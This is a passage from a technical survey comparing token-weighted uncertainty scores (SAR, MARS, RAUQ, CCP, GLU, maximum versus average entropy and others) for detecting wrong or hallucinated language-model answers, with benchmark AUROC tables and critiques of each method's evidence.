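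To show that the problem is common, Duan and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter model answer each CoQA question ten times and sorted the tokens by relevance. Most had low relevance, and together these tokens contributed most of the surprisal. Because irrelevant tokens are so numerous, Duan and colleagues added up the surprisal in each relevance band instead of averaging it, so a typical irrelevant token, such as "of", could still be easy to predict.

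The improvement in detecting wrong answers is smaller than one might expect from the example. The next table gives average AUROCs for four instruction-tuned models on the question sets TriviaQA and SciQ, with five sampled answers per question.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain average of surprisal | 0.644 |
| Plain sum of surprisal | 0.675 |
| Relevance-weighted surprisal | 0.678 |
| Sum, adjusted for agreement between sampled answers | 0.727 |
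| Relevance weights and agreement together | 0.724 |

Relevance weighting beat the plain average by 0.034 but the plain sum by only 0.003. It beat the sum in five of the eight combinations of model and question set, tied in two and did worse in one. Most of SAR's advantage comes from its other part, which counts an answer as more certain when other samples resemble it. Adding token weights to that part lowered the average result slightly here, although on CoQA with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model the combination reached 0.748, compared with 0.723 for either part alone.

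Deleting single tokens works less well on words that span several tokens, because a reader can often guess the whole word from the remaining part. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Sequence Entropy*, delete whole words and give every token in a word the same relevance. They designed the method for medicine, where tokenizers often break technical terms into pieces. They also measure similarity with two models and use the lower result, because general-purpose models can rate medical sentences as nearly identical whichever word is missing. Their uncertainty score is a weighted sum instead of a weighted average, because they don't divide by the total relevance.

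They tested seven models on five medical question sets. The table compares their word-level score with the plain sum and with SAR's token-level score, averaged over the models:

| Question set | Plain sum | SAR, token level | Word-level deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.697 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| MedQA | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.542 |
| MedMCQA | 0.496 | 0.507 | 0.523 |
| PubMedQA | 0.603 | 0.547 | 0.573 |
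| MedQuAD | 0.516 | 0.615 | 0.626 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.595 |

Word-level deletion beat SAR's token weights on every dataset, but its advantage over the plain sum shrinks from 0.032 to 0.012 without MedQuAD. On PubMedQA, both kinds of relevance weighting did worse than no weighting. The grading may also have contributed to word-level deletion's advantage, because Wang, Duan and colleagues judged an answer correct if a model from the same family as one of their relevance models rated it similar enough to the reference.

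Deletion also requires a separate comparison for each word. A 40-word answer needs 40 comparisons, five sampled answers of that length need 200, and Wang, Duan and colleagues' method runs each comparison through two models. The result also depends on how well the similarity model detects changes in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) tested a general-purpose sentence encoder on pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact, and reports an average similarity of 0.91 even though the answers contradicted each other. SAR used a different model, but if a model's similarity score barely changes when "Paris" becomes "Madrid", it may also barely change when an important word is deleted.

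### Learned importance

One way to avoid repeated deletions is to train a model to predict their effect. In *MARS*, Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) start with a model that judges whether an answer to a question agrees with a reference answer. They give it the full answer as the reference and the same answer with one phrase missing as the answer to be judged. If the model gives the shortened answer a probability $o$ of being correct, the missing phrase gets a preliminary importance of $1-o$. They then train a smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to divide an answer into phrases and predict their importance in a single pass.

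The weight on token $t$ is half uniform and half learned:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{2T} + \frac{u_t}{2},$$

where the importance values $u_t$ add up to 1. For "Mars is the Red Planet", with one token per word and all the learned importance on "Mars", the planet's name gets a weight of 0.6 and the other four words get 0.1 each. Such a lopsided split isn't unusual. The formula that turns preliminary values into $u_t$ is so steep that a lead of 0.05 multiplies the importance by 148, so nearly all the learned half goes to one phrase unless two are almost tied. The uniform half limits the damage if the model picks the wrong phrase.

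Across five models and three sets of general-knowledge questions, MARS raised the AUROC of the plain average by a mean of 2.8 points (on a scale from 0 to 100). The gains ranged from 0.4 points on WebQA (64.1 to 64.5) to 5.8 points on TriviaQA with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (68.2 to 74.0). Semantic entropy, which already groups sampled answers by meaning, improved by at most 1.5 points with MARS. All the baselines were length-normalised, so these comparisons don't show whether MARS beats the plain sum.

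When Bakman and colleagues measured importance for single tokens instead of phrases, the score for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TriviaQA fell from 75.1 to 72.5. They also tried giving a phrase's whole weight to one of its tokens. Choosing the least probable token gave 75.1, the same as sharing the weight equally, while choosing the most probable gave 69.9, slightly below the unweighted 70.2. Their explanation is that once a model has written "Shake", the ending "speare" is almost certain and carries no information about whether the answer is right. So token uncertainty can be a good basis for dividing the weight within an important phrase, even though it doesn't reliably identify which phrases are important.

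The extra model adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a 7-billion-parameter system. Bakman and colleagues tested MARS only in English and on questions with a definite answer. On 415 medical questions, whose answers were often several sentences long, MARS improved on the plain average only from 62.4 to 62.9.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* takes token weights from an encoder trained for a different task, which is to place correct answers to a question close together and wrong answers further away. To do so, the encoder has to rely on the tokens that state the fact and ignore those that vary between phrasings. Each token's weight is the length of the encoder's internal vector for it, and the uncertainty score is the weighted average of token entropies.

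Across six models and six datasets, three of which have questions about images, the average AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.678. It rose most on TriviaQA, from 0.669 to 0.769. It fell from 0.738 to 0.699 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, possibly because an answer to such a question has more than one token that matters. Computing the weights takes only one extra pass through the encoder for each answer, but training the encoder required many sampled answers that another model had graded as right or wrong.

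### Attention

A language model already computes a measure of how tokens depend on one another. When it produces a token, each attention head (one of several parallel components within a layer) assigns weights to the preceding tokens. Using these weights requires no additional model, but it requires access to the model's internals.

RAUQ, which *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) introduced, starts from the observation that certain heads pay less attention to the preceding token when the model is about to make something up. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) sets out the steps. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head that gives the most attention, on average, to the immediately preceding token. It then works through the answer, combining each token's own probability with the confidence passed on from the one before:

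$$c_t = \alpha\,p_t(y_t) + (1-\alpha)\,a_{t,t-1}\,c_{t-1}.$$

The layer's uncertainty is the average of $-\ln c_t$, and the final score is the highest value among the layers.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a full stop with a probability of 0.95 gives 80% of its attention to the preceding word. The full stop gets a confidence of 0.87 if that word had a confidence of 0.99, but only 0.70 if the word was "Edinburgh" with a confidence of 0.55. RAUQ therefore lessens the dilution without discounting predictable tokens. They keep an equal share of the average but count as less certain when they follow a doubtful word. The method adds less than 1% to the running time, and its developers report state-of-the-art results on twelve datasets with nine open models.

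DRAGIN, which decides mid-answer whether a model should look something up, is closer to entropy weighting. It multiplies each token's entropy by the largest attention weight that any later token gives it, and by 0 for stop words or 1 for all other words. A high product triggers a search. The separate stop-word factor implies that entropy alone does not reliably remove stop words. But the method's overall success doesn't show how much each factor contributes, which would require testing it with one factor removed at a time. DRAGIN's aim also differs from that of a score that ranks finished answers.

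Attention is also an imperfect measure of importance, because some models give a disproportionate share of it to the start-of-text marker, whatever the question. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) therefore sets that marker's attention weight to zero before using attention to select tokens from long reasoning.

### Harmless hesitation over an important word

All the importance measures so far share the limitation that they can give a high weight to a word when the model is uncertain only about phrasing. Suppose a model is choosing between "painting" and "art" as a person's field of study. Deleting the chosen word would remove much of the sentence's meaning, so a relevance measure gives it a high weight. The choice may still be harmless, because either word would make the sentence true.

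*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a model's choice of word. The first is about what to discuss next, such as a person's field of study or year of graduation. The second is about how to word the same fact. The third is about the fact itself, such as whether the field was painting or sculpture, and only this kind suggests an error.

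Their claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, tries to isolate it. The method takes the ten most probable candidates at a position and puts each in place of the word that the model wrote. An entailment model, trained to judge how one sentence bears on another, then compares the two versions. If the new version entails the original, the candidates count as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the candidate counts as a rival fact. If the verdict is neutral, the candidate belongs to a different topic and drops out. Writing $E$ for the candidates that entail the original and $C$ for those that contradict it,

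$$\mathrm{CCP}_t = \frac{\sum_{v \in E} p_t(v)}{\sum_{v \in E \cup C} p_t(v)}.$$

The table shows two made-up positions after "She studied", where the model writes "painting" both times.

| Probability | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | painting (written) | painting (written) |
| 0.30 | at (different topic) | sculpture (contradicts) |
| 0.20 | art (same meaning) | acting (contradicts) |
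| 0.10 | sculpture (contradicts) | at (different topic) |

The surprisal is 0.92 nats and the entropy 1.28 nats in both cases. The relevance of "painting" is also the same, because the sentence is the same. But CCP is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86, in the first case and 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, in the second. No weight based on entropy or on the written sentence could distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the alternatives mean.

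Multiplying the CCP values of all the words in a claim, and subtracting the product from 1, gives the claim's uncertainty. Fadeeva and colleagues tested it on biographies of 100 famous people, which GPT-4 split into short factual claims and an automatic fact-checker labelled. They compared it with the highest token entropy in each claim, the most extreme form of entropy weighting:

| Model that wrote the biographies | CCP | Highest token entropy | Product of word probabilities |
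|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna 13b | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Jais 13b | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

CCP did best for all four models. Its margin was smaller for GPT-3.5-turbo, possibly because that model's interface returned only five candidates per position. On 100 claims checked by hand, CCP scored 0.78, while using the highest token entropy scored 0.69. CCP also did best on biographies in Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

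The entailment model adds 3% to 8% to the running time, depending on its size, but that figure excludes splitting the text into claims and matching them to its words. The method is also sensitive to how much context the entailment model is given. The AUROC for Vicuna was 0.66 when the context was only the claim's earlier words, but 0.59 when it was everything earlier in the sentence, because the shared context obscured the difference and too many candidates appeared to have the same meaning. Entailment models can also miss that two sentences mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* reports that one gave pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." an average similarity of only 0.29. CCP avoids part of this problem by changing one word at a time, so the two versions have nearly the same length and form.

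### A direct test of the stop list

CCP includes a stop list as well. Fadeeva and colleagues set it to 1 for every word on the English list in NLTK, a widely used software library, so those words never add to a claim's uncertainty. They checked the effect by also scoring stop words like any other word, both for CCP and for the product of word probabilities, which they call maximum probability. The AUROCs for Vicuna 13b were:

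| Score | Stop words scored normally | Stop words treated as certain |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.03 |
| Maximum probability | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |

Both differences are within the reported spread. Fadeeva and colleagues write in the main text that the rule slightly helps maximum probability, but their table shows a slight loss. The comparison is one of the few direct tests of the idea behind entropy weighting, that function words add noise to a token-based score. Removing those words completely made no detectable difference to the ordinary probability score.

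The test covers only one model and one kind of text, and it could easily miss a real effect of one or two points. The claims also contained only the words that a language model had picked out as supporting each fact, which may have already removed some function words. If CCP's gain is real, it may have more to do with the entailment model than with noise in the probabilities. There is no sensible answer to whether a sentence fragment ending in "of" contradicts one ending in "in", and the stop list avoids such comparisons.

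### Finding the wrong words in a biography

Yeh and colleagues compared several of these methods on HalluEntity, their dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies are divided into 18,785 "entities", which here means any meaningful units of text, including single function words. GPT-4o marked each entity as correct or hallucinated using existing fact-checks, and the researchers verified the labels. About 15% of the entities are hallucinated. The table gives the results with probabilities from Llama3-8B. The second measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would give about 0.15. The last column is the share of hallucinated entities detected with each score at the cut-off that best balances false alarms against misses.

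| Score | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 66% |

CCP reaches 100% only because it flags every entity at that cut-off. The ranking of the methods changes little from model to model. Across 17 models, Focus scored between 0.74 and 0.79, SAR between 0.65 and 0.71, and entropy between 0.54 and 0.66.

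Hallucination rates differ sharply by part of speech, which gives a keyword filter an opening:

| Part of speech | Share of words | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |

However, part of this pattern comes from the labelling rules. Neutral words such as "he", "on" and "in" count as correct by default, even in a false statement. If a biography gives the wrong birthplace, "Ramos Mejia" is labelled as hallucinated but the "in" before it isn't. Prepositions probably reach 11.7% only because some belong to longer entities. A method that scores function words as zero therefore gets most of them right automatically.

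The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much this is worth. Consider a score that ignores the model's probabilities and gives 1 to nouns, names, adjectives and numbers and 0 to everything else. Those classes make up 47% of the words, and 32% of the words in them are hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues' figures for named and other words imply an overall rate of about 22%. The score would then flag about 69% of hallucinated words and 41% of correct ones. With only two possible values, its AUROC is

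$$\frac{1 + 0.69 - 0.41}{2} = 0.64.$$

That result is well above those for surprisal and entropy, and close to SAR's, even though it uses no measure of uncertainty. The calculation is approximate because it counts words instead of entities, but it suggests that much of Focus's lead comes from using information about which words can be labeled wrong.

The test also measures how well a method locates errors, whereas entropy weighting is meant to score a whole answer. In a whole-answer score, a weight sets a token's share of the total, but in locating errors, a weight of zero in effect labels the token correct. A method could do well at one task and badly at the other. For example, a filter that flags all names can't tell which of two answers is wrong if both contain a name.

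CCP's poor result may be partly due to the experimental setup. ChatGPT wrote the text and other models supplied the probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues had criticised this arrangement because a second model's uncertainty can differ from that of the model that wrote the text. Yeh and colleagues' formula for CCP also omits the stop list and gives the entailment model the preceding context, although Fadeeva and colleagues had found that too much context hurts performance.

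SAR missed an incorrect "Santa Cruz" because deleting either word hardly changed the similarity. Focus ignored "is" and "to", as intended, but flagged "American" and "A Bronx Tale" where they were correct. Focus also missed more errors than plain surprisal did among verbs, auxiliaries and adverbs, many of which its filter removes.

Hallucination rates also varied with position: 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Surprisal tended to be highest at the beginning and fall later, which is a problem for any method that favours uncertain tokens. Focus passes uncertainty forward, which helped it catch more errors towards the end, such as a football club that followed from an earlier false statement, but also raised more false alarms there.

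### Errors in the discounted words

HalluEntity rarely labels function words as wrong, so it can't show the main risk of removing them. NLTK's English stop list includes "not", "no", "before", "after", "above" and "below". If a model is unsure whether a drug should be taken before or after a meal, a stop list hides uncertainty that the patient needs to know about. CCP could in principle handle this case, since the two instructions contradict each other, but it skips the comparison for words on its stop list. Deleting the word could also reveal its importance, if the similarity model detects the change. Entropy weighting keeps this uncertainty in the score as long as the model splits its probability between the two words.

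Words can also be uninformative and still show where a request was unclear. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, trained a model to turn plain-English requests into commands for a network switch. Each command mixes fixed keywords from the manufacturer's syntax with values such as a port number or user name. A filter that discounts template words would remove the keywords first.

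They wrote or selected 198 requests with known kinds of ambiguity and averaged the entropy separately for keywords and values. Entropy on the values was associated with requests that left out a value or only hinted at it. Entropy on the keywords was associated with requests that described the task vaguely, for instance by using another manufacturer's name for a feature. A score that counted only the values would have left out the keyword entropy, which was a sign that the model was unsure which command the user wanted.

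## Does concentrating on high-entropy tokens find more wrong answers?

The cleanest way to test token weights is to score the same answers twice, changing only the weights. These tests usually compare the average token entropy with the maximum, the most extreme form of entropy weighting. They are only a rough guide to milder weights, because the AUROC of a self-weighted score can fall outside the range between those of the average and the maximum.

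The maximum was clearly better than the average for computer programs and slightly better for short answers. For answers of a sentence or more, the two differed by at most 0.02 in either direction. For long answers, neither was much better than guessing.

### Programs

*Functional Entropy* has the clearest result. Five commercial models wrote programs for 1,711 problems, using greedy decoding. The researchers ran unit tests on the Python and Java programs and compared the output of each SQL query with that of a reference query, so grading didn't rely on another model. The table gives the AUROC of average token entropy, then of maximum token entropy.

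| Model | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.582 → 0.770 | 0.598 → 0.644 | 0.528 → 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.695 → 0.766 | 0.536 → 0.652 | 0.558 → 0.654 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.774 → 0.797 | 0.589 → 0.674 | 0.662 → 0.712 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.776 → 0.779 | 0.551 → 0.632 | 0.694 → 0.687 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 → 0.768 | 0.644 → 0.653 | 0.632 → 0.706 |

The maximum had the higher AUROC in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 0.063 on average. The exception was a loss of 0.007, which is too small to be meaningful with only 270 SQL problems. The gain depended heavily on the model, averaging 0.086 for the three Gemini models and 0.028 for the two GPT-4o models. In Python, the GPT-4o models gained less than 0.01.

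Dilution is a likely reason for the gain, because syntax and earlier definitions determine much of a program. However, a longer program is more likely to have a high maximum, so some of the gain could come from length.

The same contrast gave a weaker result with surprisal. The least probable token did better than the length-normalised probability in 11 of the 15 comparisons, by 0.041 on average, but it did worse on Python for both GPT-4o models. A correct program can contain an improbable token for harmless reasons, such as an unusual variable name. That name would probably raise the entropy too, so such tokens don't explain why entropy worked better.

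Even the maximum entropy missed many wrong answers. On Python it scored between 0.77 and 0.80, while functional entropy, the method the paper is named after, scored between 0.83 and 0.86. Functional entropy takes far more compute, because it samples ten more programs and has another model group them by what they do.

### Short, medium and long answers

For ordinary language, the best evidence on answer length comes from models that take both images and text. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Short answers were multiple-choice options or brief phrases, medium ones were complete sentences, and long ones were full responses to open-ended requests. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models and three runs. The standard deviation between runs was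 at most 0.01.

| Score | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, temperature 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Maximum entropy, temperature 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Average entropy, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Maximum entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The maximum gained only 0.02 in long answers, although dilution should hurt the average most there. Seifi and colleagues suggest that whether a long answer is right depends much less on the entropy of any single token. Even a correct response of several sentences will usually contain some very uncertain token, such as the first token of a sentence.

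Suppose a system answers as many questions as it can while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. If it ranks answers by their maximum entropy at temperature 1, it could answer 49% of the short-answer questions but only 9% of the long-answer ones. Perfect ranking would allow 78% and 70%.

A different kind of score worked better for longer answers. It asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True", which gave an AUROC of 0.72 for both sentences and long answers. Seifi and colleagues therefore propose using maximum entropy for answers of up to five words and the true-or-false question for anything longer. This rule averaged 0.74 over all the benchmarks, compared with 0.67 for maximum entropy alone. Across the three size groups, from the smallest models to the largest, the AUROC of the true-or-false question rose from 0.66 to 0.75, while maximum entropy stayed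 at 0.67 to 0.68.

### Temperature can matter more than the weights

On short answers, measuring the entropy at a different temperature raised the AUROC by 0.12 or 0.13, while replacing the average with the maximum raised it by only 0.01 or 0.02.

A low temperature sharpens every next-token distribution, but some more than others. Suppose two positions have two candidate tokens each, with probabilities at temperature 1 of 0.55 and 0.45 at the first position and 0.70 and 0.30 at the second. Their entropies are similar, at 0.69 and 0.61 nats. At temperature 0.1, the entropies fall to 0.36 and 0.002. Nearly all the remaining entropy comes from the position that was close to a tie, so even a plain average behaves like a heavily weighted one. This may be why the average and the maximum were so close at temperature 0.1. It also suggests that concentrating on the few positions closest to a tie discards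 useful information about the others.

Seifi and colleagues obtained the temperature-1 entropies by generating a second answer, then used them to judge the first. Some of the gain in the comparison of temperatures may therefore come from the second answer diverging from the first, which they regard as part of the signal.

A second answer isn't always necessary. Moslonka and colleagues note that common software for running models, including OpenAI's interface, typically returns log-probabilities computed at temperature 1, whatever temperature was used to pick the tokens. In their test of one model with such log-probabilities, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed the AUROC by less than one point out of 100. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from measuring entropy on the sharpened distribution, not from generating the answer at a low temperature.

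### Adding the maximum to the average

Villani and colleagues' Calibrated Entropy Score keeps the average token entropy and adds the maximum to it, using a reference set of token entropies. They tested it on ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, with 500 greedy answers for each model and benchmark pair. The median answer length was 4 to 15 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

The combined score barely improved on the plain average. Its median AUROC over the 80 experiments was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for the plain average. Comparing the two within each experiment is more informative. In the published tables, the combined score's mean gain was 0.006, and it was higher in 54 experiments, lower in 21 and tied to three decimals in 5.

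The standard error of a single result was usually between 0.02 and 0.08, so hardly any individual differences are reliable, though their direction was more consistent. Villani and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million for the paired comparison, but this probably overstates the evidence because the experiments reuse the same questions and closely related models.

The gains were uneven across benchmarks:

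| Benchmark | Kind of question | Mean gain over the average |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and sorting facts from a passage | 0.013 |
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic stories | 0.011 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 0.009 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.008 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 0.006 |
| Natural Questions | Facts from memory | 0.000 |
| SQuAD | Finding a phrase in a passage | 0.000 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in several steps | 0.000 |

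The lack of a gain on GSM8K is surprising if dilution is the main problem, since multi-step solutions should contain plenty of predictable text. The GSM8K result also varied by model. Adding the maximum raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.685 for Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 0.749 to 0.726 for GPT-4.1 nano. Across all the benchmarks, the gain averaged 0.008 for the six open-weight models and 0.003 for the four commercial ones.

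The baseline also has a problem. The tables list perplexity, which averages surprisal, separately from length-normalised entropy, yet the two have identical AUROCs in all 80 experiments. The two quantities differ even under greedy decoding, so they should not rank thousands of answers identically. Villani and colleagues probably entered the results of one calculation twice. If those results were for average surprisal, the comparison changed the quantity being averaged as well as adding the maximum.

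The reference set contributed almost nothing to the ranking. Building it from all the answers worked as well as building it from correct answers only, and replacing half of its entropies with ones from wrong answers changed the median AUROC by 0.0002. One weakness in the design is that the same 500 answers served both to build the reference set and to test the score. But the score can't have gained much from seeing their labels, because it works as well without them.

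Villani and colleagues also tried 44 ways of combining the average, median, maximum and quartiles. The geometric mean of the average and the maximum had the best average rank. But they compared the combinations on the same 80 experiments, so this one may not rank first on new data.

### Why longer answers need not be easier

Villani and colleagues have further evidence for their claim that the average discards information. They pooled the token entropies from right and wrong answers separately and subtracted each pool's mean. The remaining distributions still differed significantly in all 80 experiments. But with thousands of tokens in a pool, a test can detect differences far too small to help with a single answer. Before they subtracted the means, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves was typically only 10 percentage points.

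Their theory predicts that small differences become useful in long answers. If $\mu_0$ is the mean token entropy in correct answers and the alarm threshold corresponds to a higher mean $\mu$, the chance of a false alarm on a correct answer of $T$ tokens is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2T(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln V)^2}\right),$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The bound shrinks quickly as $T$ grows, but it says very little about short answers. With ten tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 and a threshold 0.5 nats above the mean, it only guarantees that at most 96% of correct answers will raise a false alarm.

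To check the prediction for long answers, Villani and colleagues made artificial answers by drawing entropies at random from the two pools. The rates of false alarms and missed errors were both between 30% and 40% at about ten tokens, and had fallen below 0.1% by 1,000 tokens.

Seifi and colleagues' tests on real long answers gave very different results from the simulation, with the maximum scoring 0.57 and the average 0.55. This is probably because the simulation spreads the signs of error evenly. It draws every token of a wrong answer from the "wrong" pool, so each one adds a little evidence. A real answer can be wrong in a single clause and right everywhere else, and then most of its tokens add only noise. The models and tasks also differed, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on the theory for essays or reports.

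### Learning the weights from graded answers

Moslonka and colleagues report larger gains with weights learned from examples. Their baseline, the entropy production rate, is the average token entropy estimated from the 15 most probable candidates. Their learned version splits each token's entropy into the contributions of the first-ranked candidate, the second-ranked candidate and so on. If $p_{k,t}$ is the probability of the candidate ranked $k$ at position $t$, its contribution is

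$$c_{k,t} = -p_{k,t}\log_2 p_{k,t}.$$

At the city's name in the Edinburgh answer, where the probabilities were 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the contributions are 0.47, 0.53 and 0.22 bits. The learned score is

$$\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{15}\beta_k\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_{k,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{15}\gamma_k \max_t c_{k,t}.$$

The first sum contains averages over the answer, and the second contains the highest contribution at each rank, so a brief spike can affect the score. Logistic regression fits the 31 coefficients to answers graded as right or wrong. Setting every $\beta_k$ to 1 and the other coefficients to zero gives the plain entropy production rate.

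They trained the weights only on TriviaQA and tested them on separate questions from that set and on two other tasks. One of these tasks used 50 questions about a company's annual report, and the aim was to detect whether the model had answered without the relevant pages. The table shows AUROCs on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. HalluDetect is an earlier detector that also learns from token probabilities and graded answers.

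| Test | Entropy production rate | HalluDetect | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.4 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| WebQuestions | 65.3 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
| Missing pages | 82.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 |

The learned weights beat the plain average in all twelve comparisons, by 1.4 to 8.7 points. People agreed with the automatic judge on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333 answers, so the grading was fairly dependable.

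But the learned score adds three things: graded examples, a separate weight for each rank, and the maxima. Moslonka and colleagues don't test it without the maxima, so their results don't show that spikes caused the gain. HalluDetect's results suggest that much of the gain comes from training on graded answers. The rank weights also depend on a candidate's position in the list rather than on entropy, and the fitting allows some of them to be negative.

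The learned score still sometimes flagged uncertainty that was only about style or sentence structure, like the uncertainty over "The" in the Edinburgh answer. Moslonka and colleagues saw this mistake more often near the beginning of an answer.

### The most uncertain tokens, with hidden states

Medina and colleagues' Global-Local Uncertainty (GLU) score averages only the most uncertain tokens, but it also includes a factor between 1 and 2 that grows as the model's hidden states, its internal representations of the text, become more scattered. Its results therefore may not test the stop-word argument alone.

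They tested it on greedy answers from three models, with 9, 12 and 7 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The mean AUROC over the 18 settings was 0.676. The average log-probability, which weights all tokens equally, scored 0.655. LogTokU, an earlier score that estimates from a model's raw outputs how much evidence supports each candidate token, scored 0.574. The means over the three models show how much depended on the task:

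| Benchmark | Average log-probability | LogTokU | GLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.602 |
| TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.696 | 0.824 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.704 | 0.687 | 0.785 |
| ArabicaQA (questions in Arabic) | 0.644 | 0.516 | 0.589 |
| LongForm (long answers) | 0.472 | 0.467 | 0.503 |
| School mathematics over several turns | 0.715 | 0.481 | 0.757 |

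GLU had a higher AUROC than the average log-probability in 12 of the 18 settings. Its largest gain, 0.080, was on competition mathematics, where answers probably contain long stretches of predictable working. It did worse on Arabic questions for all three models. On long answers, none of the scores was useful on average. For the Gemma model, all three scores had AUROCs well below 0.5, so answers with higher uncertainty scores were more often right.

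In their appendix, Medina and colleagues compare GLU with LogTokU, the attention-based score RAUQ, the average log-probability, and a true-or-false question put to the model. GLU had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in nine settings. Their main table leaves out the last two methods, which makes the result look more decisive, with GLU best in 13 of 18 settings.

These results don't isolate the effect of the choice of tokens. Compared with the average log-probability, GLU uses entropy instead of surprisal, drops most tokens, and adds a measure of evidence and a factor based on the hidden states. Medina and colleagues tested many variants of GLU, but all of them select uncertain tokens and use the hidden states in some way. They didn't test the same selection without the hidden states, or the same hidden-state factor with an average over all tokens.

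One variant used fewer tokens when the hidden states were more scattered, cutting the number by at most half. It scored 0.675, so the number of selected tokens seems to matter little within that range. Another variant kept GLU's selection and hidden-state factor but measured each token's uncertainty as LogTokU does. It scored 0.574, the same as LogTokU.

LogTokU's poor result is therefore weak evidence about token selection. Medina and colleagues give its formula for a single token but don't state how they combined the tokens. Still, the variant suggests that the token measure was the main problem, because replacing it with one based on ordinary entropy raised AUROC by about 0.10, far more than GLU's whole advantage over the average log-probability.

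### Choosing the first token of a short answer

When an answer is only a name or a date, a score can use one position without searching for the highest entropy. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measure confidence at the first token of the answer, after skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable candidates, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute

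$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}.$$

With the made-up probabilities from the original example, if a model answered the question about Scotland with just "Edinburgh", the entropy would be 0.845 nats and the confidence 0.82. In the full sentence, the first token is "The", with an entropy of 0.938 nats and a confidence of 0.80. The values are similar, but those for "The" measure how sure the model is about the opening of the sentence. The method works only when the question and prompt lead the model to begin with the answer.

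Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA, which covers facts about both well-known and obscure subjects, and TriviaQA. They compared first-token confidence with methods that sample ten more answers:

| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Share of samples with the same meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 |
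| Share of samples with the same wording | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Share of samples with the same first word | 0.802 | 0.703 |

First-token confidence was significantly better than agreement in meaning in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Gabriel and Wang describe the two as roughly matched, which seems fair. The comparison with agreement on the first word is surprising, since both measure uncertainty at nearly the same place. Ten samples give only a crude measure, however. If the top word has a probability of 0.95 for one question and 0.85 for another, all ten samples will begin with it 60% of the time for the first question and 20% for the second. Both questions can therefore show perfect agreement, while the entropy distinguishes them every time.

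That first token seems to contain most of the information the samples provide. Combining its confidence with agreement in meaning among the samples raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. This fits the earlier finding that once a model has written "Shake", the rest of "Shakespeare" adds almost no information.

This isn't evidence for entropy weighting, because the method picks its token by position and gives it full weight even when its entropy is close to zero. Gabriel and Wang also don't compare the method with the average or maximum over the whole answer, so their results don't show how much ignoring the later tokens helps.

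### Windows in long reasoning

For long chains of reasoning, another option is to average entropy over a sliding window of consecutive tokens and use the highest window average as the score. This dilutes high-entropy tokens less than averaging over the whole text, without making the score depend on a single token.

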